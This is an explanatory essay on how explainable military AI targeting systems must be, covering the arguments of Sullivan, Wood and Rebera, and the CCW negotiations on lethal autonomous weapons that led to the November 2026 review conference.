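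The rule is harder to apply when two models perform almost equally well. Suppose one model scores 94.0% with an explainability of 3, and another scores 93.8% with an explainability of 5. Read literally, the rule selects the first. But if testers used 2,000 cases, the standard error of each score is about half a percentage point, so a lead of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. A state could decide before testing to treat differences of less than, say, one point as ties, and to break ties by choosing the more explainable model. Performance would still come first for larger differences.

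The rule also compares only models that somebody has built. An army that commissions nothing but neural networks may find them all about equally hard to explain, and will then rank them by performance alone. To weigh explainability fairly, the army would have to commission at least one serious attempt at a readable model.

### The case for restoring explainability

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that armed forces should make explainability a priority again. He starts with the role of explanations in law generally, where police officers must give reasons for an arrest and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. In war, too, whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the attacker's explanation for it is true.

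Sullivan distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how neural networks process information and how people think. He expects all three to affect military systems, but considers the mismatch the hardest to address because training users or disclosing more about the systems won't remove it.

Some judgments that IHL requires are especially hard to make without reasons. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but according to a US Navy handbook, international law doesn't define direct participation. Combatants have to decide honestly, from all the available facts, whether someone is taking part. If a system classifies a man as a direct participant without showing which facts led to that output, the officer has little to base that decision on.

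Proportionality raises a similar difficulty. Germany holds that nobody can assess military advantage by abstract calculation, and Canada holds that a commander must have an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute to the military's aims. Sullivan concludes that if an opaque system weighs civilian harm against military advantage, the commander loses control of the assessment to an unknown degree.

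This is a strong argument against systems that return a finished judgment, such as "proportionate" or "taking part in hostilities". It is weaker against a system that only estimates how many people are in a building, because the commander still makes that judgment. An opaque model may be acceptable for that task if tests show that its estimates are accurate.

Sullivan doesn't say how much performance an army should give up for explainability. He may think the loss would often be small, since he describes the trade-off as a belief and doubts that black-box models always do better. His prediction that adopting systems nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe" is stronger than his argument supports, because testing can make some opaque systems predictable enough to use.

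### Soldiers as handlers

Wood thinks explanations mostly help the people who design AI systems and those who investigate unwanted behaviour, and are much less useful to the soldiers who use the systems. He points out that many autonomous weapons have worked for decades with little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can learn this in training without becoming engineers.

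Wood argues that the same is true of opaque AI. He says soldiers most need to be able to predict the system's behaviour and to have practised working with it. He also warns that an explanation may make people underestimate how likely a system is to make mistakes. The apartment-pricing experiments give this worry some support.

Wood compares opaque systems to the dogs that armies use. Nobody can fully explain why a dog does what it does, but someone who has trained with it for long enough can tell how it will react. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood 2026), he proposes calling the soldiers who work with opaque systems "handlers" instead of "users", because he thinks this would make it clearer that they are responsible for what happens, just as a dog's handler is.

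The same paper argues against rating a system's trustworthiness on a single scale. It draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to mean that something is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. A targeting system that holds back when civilians are near may strike its targets less reliably, but holding back makes it more ethical. Any rule that puts performance first has the same problem, unless it counts holding back at the right time as good performance.

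In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good character, trained judgment and minimal knowledge of how it works. They imagine a security service whose object-recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat. Somebody looks at the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and dismisses the alert.

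They acknowledge that the outcome could be very different if the same software controlled a weapon that fires by itself. The weapon might be out of radio range when it made the mistake, so nobody could stop it. The users might also have been unable to restrict it beforehand to situations it could handle, because they didn't know what would cause it to fail. Good judgment can't make up for not knowing this, which is a reason to keep a minimum standard of explainability.

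The comparison with dogs has other limits. A handler may work with one dog for years, but Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a version can become obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A soldier's experience with last month's version may be a poor guide to the current one. Errors can also be more widespread than a single dog's, because a thousand drones with the same classifier can all make the same mistake on the same day.

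Handlers also learn from feedback. A soldier whose dog signals a buried bomb finds out within minutes whether the dog was right. But an officer who approves an attack on a man because software gave his phone records a high score may never find out whether he was a militant. Experience can therefore replace explanations fairly well for a gun that shoots down missiles, but not for software that scores people.

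The three positions are closer than they appear, since Kwik and Van Engers (2021) also leave the analysis of a model to designers and reviewers. The minimum for explainability could therefore depend on a person's role. Engineers and reviewers need to understand a great deal about the model, while a commander needs to understand less, except when there is no other way to check a recommendation. Sullivan's argument is strongest in that case.

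### What governments have agreed to so far

Government policies mention explainability but don't set a minimum level. Wood reports that a 2023 US Defense Department document treats it as a relevant factor in developing and using AI-enabled weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, also considers it relevant to both.

NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle and required military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" lets each member decide how understandable and transparent its systems must be. According to Sullivan, NATO's revised strategy reaffirms the principles but sets no goals for making systems explainable.

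In November 2023, the United States and several other countries adopted a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Sullivan points out that the declaration never mentions explainability or interpretability. It asks instead for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent and auditable. An army could comply while using a completely opaque neural network, if it kept good records of how engineers had built and trained it. Those records would help an investigator determine whether the training images were at fault, but they wouldn't show why the network marked a particular lorry.

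Sullivan suggests that the success of ChatGPT and similar systems contributed to the shift away from explainability by encouraging developers to build systems before working out how to explain them. He also suggests that belief in the trade-off may have strengthened that tendency. If he is right, this belief has influenced what governments ask for, even though the trade-off is doubtful for many kinds of data.

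### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible new instrument. The group had to agree by consensus, so any member state could block a text.

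The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. States were also to ensure that those effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". Before deployment, states were to make sure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapons' capabilities and limitations. The text did not use the word "explainable", and an opaque model could meet all these requirements if its users knew from tests how it would behave.

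By the final week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, the draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In one session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia objected that nobody had defined these terms or explained how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Pakistan called the paragraph the most important in its part of the text. It argued that people can anticipate a weapon's effects only if it is predictable, and that their judgment is meaningful only if the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently. It said investigators need the weapon to be traceable and explainable so that they can establish afterwards what happened and who should answer for it.

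Russia had a point, because even computer scientists don't agree on what makes a model explainable. The delegations that supported the word didn't all want it for the same purpose either. Pakistan wanted explanations mainly for investigations. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session, Britain proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. The diplomats disagreed about who needs the explanation, as Wood and Sullivan do.

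Delegations also disagreed about how predictable and explainable a system had to be. The chair had removed the word "adequate" from the paragraph because delegations found it ambiguous. Australia wanted such a qualifier restored, arguing that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects within the law. France, Singapore and Japan also favoured "adequately" or "sufficiently". The qualifier would have brought the draft close to Kwik and Van Engers' idea of a minimum. Without it, a state could argue that the text banned every deep neural network, or that a rough heat map satisfied it.

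A delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested dropping the terms "predictability", "explainability" and "traceability" if states couldn't agree on them. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already requires predictability, and a duty to understand a weapon's capabilities covers much of what people mean by explainability. Traceability had the least support elsewhere in the text, so the delegate proposed that states keep operational logs that let them reconstruct what a weapon did. Investigators would need such records whether the model was opaque or readable.

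The chair circulated a revised draft the day before the deadline. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's discussion, Chile regretted that the draft no longer included explainability alongside reliability, predictability and traceability, while Peru welcomed the provisions on those three requirements. Delegations had evidently found it easier to agree that people must be able to predict what a weapon will do than that they must be able to explain it.

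The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and said its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

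### Which systems would the text cover?

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person seems to fall outside that description. This gap is significant because systems that score people from records usually work this way, and they are the systems for which an army is most likely to find a readable model as accurate as an opaque one.

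However, Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description could cover much more than the weapon itself. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted wording requires them only to be "operating together". In a network, one sensor may collect the data, a separate program may analyse them, and the closest drone may attack. Sari thinks each part might count as a component of an autonomous weapon, and might then need a legal review. On that reading, a program that scores people would be covered if it sent its list straight to drones that attack without further approval.

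### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' report went to a conference of the treaty's member states in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though one that didn't fully reflect the group's progress. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

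The conference kept the two-year period, giving the experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, but it dropped the commitment to a treaty and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule they couldn't overrule the opponents.

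Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. The experts can still revisit the words "predictable" and "explainable" when they draft the instrument. Meanwhile, each state decides for itself how accurate a model must be, and how well its people must understand it, before its forces may use it.
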